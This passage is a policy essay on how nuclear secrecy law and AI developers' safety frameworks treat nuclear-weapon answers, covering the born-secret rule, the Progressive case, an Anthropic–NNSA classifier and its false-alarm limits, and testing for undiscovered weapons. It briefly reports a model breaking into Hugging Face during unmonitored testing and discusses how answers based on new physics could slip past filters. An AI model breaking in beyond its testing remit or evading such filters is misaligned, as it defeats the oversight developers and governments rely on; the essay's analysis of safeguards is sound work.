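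Governments already deal with this problem by refusing to confirm or deny claims. When Russian and American officials declined to say whether "red mercury" was a nickname for a real nuclear material, their silence revealed little, because they would probably have said the same either way. The American government was more open in 1998, when it admitted that its search for a pure fusion weapon had failed. The admission discouraged false hopes, but other countries also learned something about where not to look.

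An oracle could instead falsely say that a working approach is impossible. This would hide the danger only as long as people believed it, and if they discovered the lie, they would have reason to doubt every other claim of impossibility. Scientists would also waste time on false conclusions. For ordinary research, a system that sometimes lies about physics may be worse than one that declines to answer.

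Refusing a whole class of questions, whatever the answers, is the policy that reveals the least. But the class would have to include harmless questions about energy and nuclear physics, so people working on fusion power would lose a useful tool. Its boundary could also attract attention, particularly if the developer moved it soon after an internal discovery, and would reveal much less if the developer set it before anyone knew the answers.

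All of this assumes the oracle has the answer. If a chatbot with no more knowledge than physicists have refuses a question about pure fusion, the refusal shows only that its developer is cautious. The same refusal would reveal more if it came from a system that had already made major discoveries in physics. Developers should therefore choose their rules before their systems have any dangerous answers to withhold.

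## How secrecy law and AI developers treat nuclear answers

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes certain information about nuclear weapons, which can include instructions for making one, secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Other government secrets start out "in the open" and become secret only when an official classifies them, as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*.

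The first Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946, named the protected information "Restricted Data", according to *Security Classification of Information*. The current Act, passed in 1954, makes it a crime to pass on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone about to break the law.

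Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what the government has declassified. The law defines an atomic weapon as one that uses energy from "nuclear fission or nuclear transformation". This definition doesn't require uranium or plutonium, and it clearly covers a pure fusion bomb, because fusion turns one kind of nucleus into another. The Department of Energy evidently agrees, since its catalogue of declassified Restricted Data includes its 1998 admission about pure fusion.

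An isomer weapon is a less certain case because it would not turn one kind of nucleus into another. This hardly matters for hafnium, which would not explode, but the same doubt could arise over an undiscovered process.

The government has applied the rule to private work. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, reports at least two cases in which the government classified information that private parties had generated, both about enriching uranium. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, used public sources to design an atomic bomb on paper, and the government classified his design. Phillips wanted to show that almost any intelligent person could design a bomb, and that the government should therefore guard plutonium better.

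### The Progressive case

The best-known test of the rule came in 1979, when the Department of Energy sued to stop The Progressive, a political magazine, from publishing an article that explained the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Its writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and department employees and worked out the principle himself. The government accepted that his facts were publicly available, but argued that the article was dangerous because it explained together concepts that nobody had published together before.

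Judge Robert Warren reluctantly granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against publishing the article. He accepted that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

That September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive published the article in November. No higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

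The injunction delayed one article by about six months and failed as soon as someone else worked out much the same thing. Publication did no publicly known harm, but that offers little reassurance about a bomb that needs no uranium or plutonium, because Morland's readers would still have needed fissile material and the industry that Warren described.

### When the author is an AI

Kylie Zhang, a graduate student who works on AI and law at Princeton, and Peter Henderson, a professor there with a law degree, argue in a post from 2025 or later that the Act may well apply to AI. The rule protects information regardless of its source, so a chatbot that gave instructions for a nuclear bomb could be communicating Restricted Data even if it compiled them from public sources. No court appears to have applied the Act in this way.

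Zhang and Henderson go further and see a "high chance" of liability. This seems less certain, because the Act requires intent or a reason to expect harm. They argue that once the government had shown the article could be harmful, Warren more or less assumed that the magazine had reason to expect harm. They add that developers would find it hard to plead ignorance because they have warned publicly about nuclear risks. But Warren's ruling does not bind other courts. The Progressive's editors had also read the article they wanted to print, whereas a developer may never have seen the answer its system gave.

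Their reading would also discourage developers from looking for nuclear dangers and publishing what they find. Doing so would create evidence against them, while a developer that never looked could more easily claim not to have known. The two authors want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test their models. They point out that informal talks with officials might work for a handful of large companies but not for the many smaller ones that will reach the same capabilities later.

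It is also unclear which part of an AI system would be secret. Zhang and Henderson think a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, might be born secret if anyone can download them and retrieve nuclear secrets from them. If a company keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret.

Neither possibility fits a new discovery well. A system able to work out a new principle need not already contain it, just as a physicist able to predict fission in 1937 would not have held a secret before making the prediction. On the most natural reading, the secret would come into existence when the system wrote it down. The system might do this in a log that no human had read, so a company could hold Restricted Data without knowing it.

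The attorney general's power to seek an injunction would be of little use against a chatbot, because officials have to find out before publication and a chatbot answers in seconds. Officials had weeks to stop The Progressive from publishing. Criminal penalties might still discourage a company from releasing a dangerous system or a user from passing on the answer.

Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people have systems that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest concentrating on the later steps in making a bomb. This is good advice for existing kinds of bomb, and it is close to what Phillips wanted. But an easily made bomb would leave few later steps to control, so restricting the information would matter far more, though it would be no easier.

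The Act is also only American law, so it offers little protection if a foreign company's system answers a foreign user. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to help other states obtain "nuclear explosive devices", however these work. But it binds governments rather than companies, and its inspectors count uranium and plutonium. The test-ban treaty, which is not in force, would forbid exploding a new kind of bomb but would not restrict knowledge of how to make one.

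### How AI companies rank nuclear risk

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities that their models might acquire and the precautions that would follow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ranks nuclear risk below biological risk. Biological and chemical weapons are a "Tracked Category", which means that the company tests major new models against set thresholds and must have safeguards ready before it releases a model that crosses one. Nuclear and radiological weapons are only a "Research Category", for which OpenAI is still working out what the danger is and how to measure it. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.)

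OpenAI used to test for nuclear risk much as it did for the others. For its o1 model, it had nine specialists question a version that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. In April 2025 it moved nuclear risk to the lower category, citing three reasons. Basic information about bomb design is public, but building a working weapon takes far more knowledge, much of it classified. There are also "significant physical barriers to success", and OpenAI lists access to fissile material first. Finally, nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

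Despite the lower category, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons and tests whether they refuse.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, but its *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to a new model's hacking ability on 1 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons for the rewrite, neither related to nuclear weapons: the new model's hacking ability and a break-in by another model during testing.

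A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. The company wrote it to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation, so the grouping probably reflects how regulators sort these risks more than a change in the company's views.

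Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has one threshold for all four kinds of weapon. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough help, in certain "reference scenarios", to increase the expected harm on a severe scale. The threshold does not mention fissile material, but the material still matters because advice on bomb design adds little expected harm if the people who receive it can't get any.

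Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve developers' frameworks, includes version 2.2, from 2025. That version also had a shared threshold for the four kinds of weapon, so it did not formally rank nuclear risk below biological risk. Anthropic has since revised the policy. The company has relied on the American government to help it test for nuclear risk, which it attributes to the sensitivity of the information rather than the scarcity of the material.

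AI developers worry more about biological and chemical weapons than nuclear ones. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites a major safety report which found that several companies had recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. As the paper describes it, this finding did not extend to nuclear weapons.

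### If material were no longer the barrier

For existing kinds of bomb, OpenAI's ranking is reasonable. Suppose a group has a 1 in 10 chance of working out a usable design on its own and a 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining the material. Its chance of getting a bomb is then 1 in 100,000. If an AI supplies a perfect design, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000, which is still small. But if the bomb needed no scarce material, the same help would raise the chance from 1 in 10 to near certainty, adding 10,000 times as much risk as it does for existing bombs.

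OpenAI uses five criteria to decide whether to track a risk. It does not say which of them nuclear weapons fail, but its reasons suggest the first two. The table applies all five to existing nuclear weapons and to an easily made bomb that uses no uranium or plutonium.

| OpenAI's criterion | Existing nuclear weapons | An easy bomb without uranium or plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is an identifiable way for AI to cause the harm | Doubtful for small groups, which can't get the material | Only after someone discovers the principle |
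| Measurable: tests can follow the ability closely | Partly, because much of the subject is classified | Only after someone discovers the principle |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes | Yes |
| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, because states already build such weapons | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes |

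An undiscovered weapon can't meet the first two criteria, because nobody can describe how it would work or write a test for it. It would meet all five soon after its discovery, but the dangerous answer would already exist by then.

OpenAI's rules deal with new threats better in biology than in the nuclear category. The company has committed to halting development of a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat, until it has specified adequate safeguards. It has set no such threshold for a new nuclear threat. Its nuclear category would include one, since it covers any model that could significantly speed up the development of "a nuclear threat while remaining undetected", but the planned response is only to strengthen safeguards and consult the government.

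Google DeepMind's security advice would also need to change. For models that reach its threshold, it recommends a moderate level of protection against theft, partly because the people who would gain most from such a model have limited resources and are unlikely to be very good at stealing it. This reasoning suits a model that helps amateurs, but a way to make nuclear weapons without fissile material would also be valuable to governments, some of which are very capable of stealing models.

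### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons, built with the NNSA, the agency in charge of American warheads. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes its purpose as distinguishing a scientist who asks about reactors from a spy who wants weapon secrets.

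Anthropic and the NNSA had been working together since April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that people without access to the underlying secrets could use it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.

The agency could not share its secrets and the company would not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented examples. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning examples and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

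Those three figures imply that about 73 per cent of the examples were concerning. If there were 300 examples, roughly 80 were harmless, and even with a perfect score on those 80, the classifier's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4 per cent. Even a low rate matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If one in 10,000 were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case it caught.

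Anthropic saw false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of real conversations. The classifier flagged some discussions of nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which looks at several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. This is better evidence that it works than its results on invented examples, because the employees had not written their questions for the classifier.

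These are good results for a first attempt at a difficult problem, but they measure only how well the classifier recognises what the NNSA already considers dangerous. The agency supplied the warning signs and some of the examples, and checked the labels. This was sensible, since the agency knows far more about nuclear weapons than any AI company. But it means we can infer almost nothing from the score of 96.2 per cent about how the classifier would treat a principle the NNSA has never heard of.

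### DeepMind's search for nuclear physicists

AI companies are also hiring their own specialists. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was looking for analysts in July 2026 to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. That October, Google DeepMind advertised for physicists and nuclear engineers to assess whether its models could help spread nuclear weapons.

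Google DeepMind's job listing seems like a sensible description of a difficult role, though Wilkins (2026) calls it odd in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists*. The company is seeking people who have a doctorate in a field such as plasma physics, or equivalent experience, and who have worked with American government laboratories. Experience at a major laser facility is an advantage. The role includes work on "fission, fusion, and thermonuclear weapons proliferation".

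The listing names fusion separately from thermonuclear weapons, which already use fusion. This suggests that DeepMind may have pure fusion weapons in mind, but the listing doesn't use that term, and DeepMind may just have wanted a complete list. Either way, a plasma physicist with laser fusion experience would be well placed to judge a model's claims about ignition, but a specialist in uranium enrichment might not be.

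The tests must be "demonstrably unclassified", so DeepMind wants people who can develop "proxies", meaning questions in ordinary science that stand in for questions about weapons. A model that does well on the proxies would presumably do well on the weapons questions too. Someone with access to classified information could check this for existing weapons, but nobody could check it for an undiscovered weapon, because nobody knows which parts of ordinary science it would depend on.

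### Testing for something nobody knows

An earlier Google DeepMind job advertisement, *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)*, compares writing such tests to writing exams for students. An examiner needs to know the right answers, so the tests cannot cover a discovery that nobody has made. They can still measure whether a model knows what weapon scientists know, and perhaps whether it is good enough at physics to find something new.

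A filter has a similar limit, although it could still catch an answer based on a new principle. A request for a powerful explosive, or an answer describing one, would probably look dangerous whatever physics it involved. A discovery that came out of honest research on something else would be harder to catch, because the answer might contain none of the signs that experts associate with nuclear weapons.

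Developers could add a check that does not depend on known secrets. The four conditions for a substitute for uranium and plutonium (energy, trigger, speed and supply) are public and fairly general. If an answer described something as meeting all four, the developer could withhold it until a physicist had read it. Most of the answers withheld would be mistaken, as the claims about hafnium were, but the check would still be worthwhile for a system that made real discoveries.

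Such a check should not wait until a company believes its model can make a dangerous discovery. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use test results to decide when to apply their strongest precautions, but a test of what physicists already know might not reveal that a model had found something new in nuclear physics.

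All of this is hard for outsiders to judge because the NNSA's list of warning signs is not public, and publishing it or the detailed tests would itself be an information hazard. Independent scientists therefore can't tell whether the tests even cover bombs without fissile material. Companies could safely reveal at least that much, since DeepMind has already published a job description that mentions fusion weapons, and the American government admitted decades ago that it had tried to build one.

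If a check found a dangerous answer, the company's employees might be holding Restricted Data as soon as they read it. They would need to know in advance which official to call, and that official would need a physicist with the right clearance who could tell a real discovery from a mistake. Herzog and colleagues observe that AI companies usually learn about serious risks long before governments can respond, so the company's staff would probably be the first to decide what to do with the answer.
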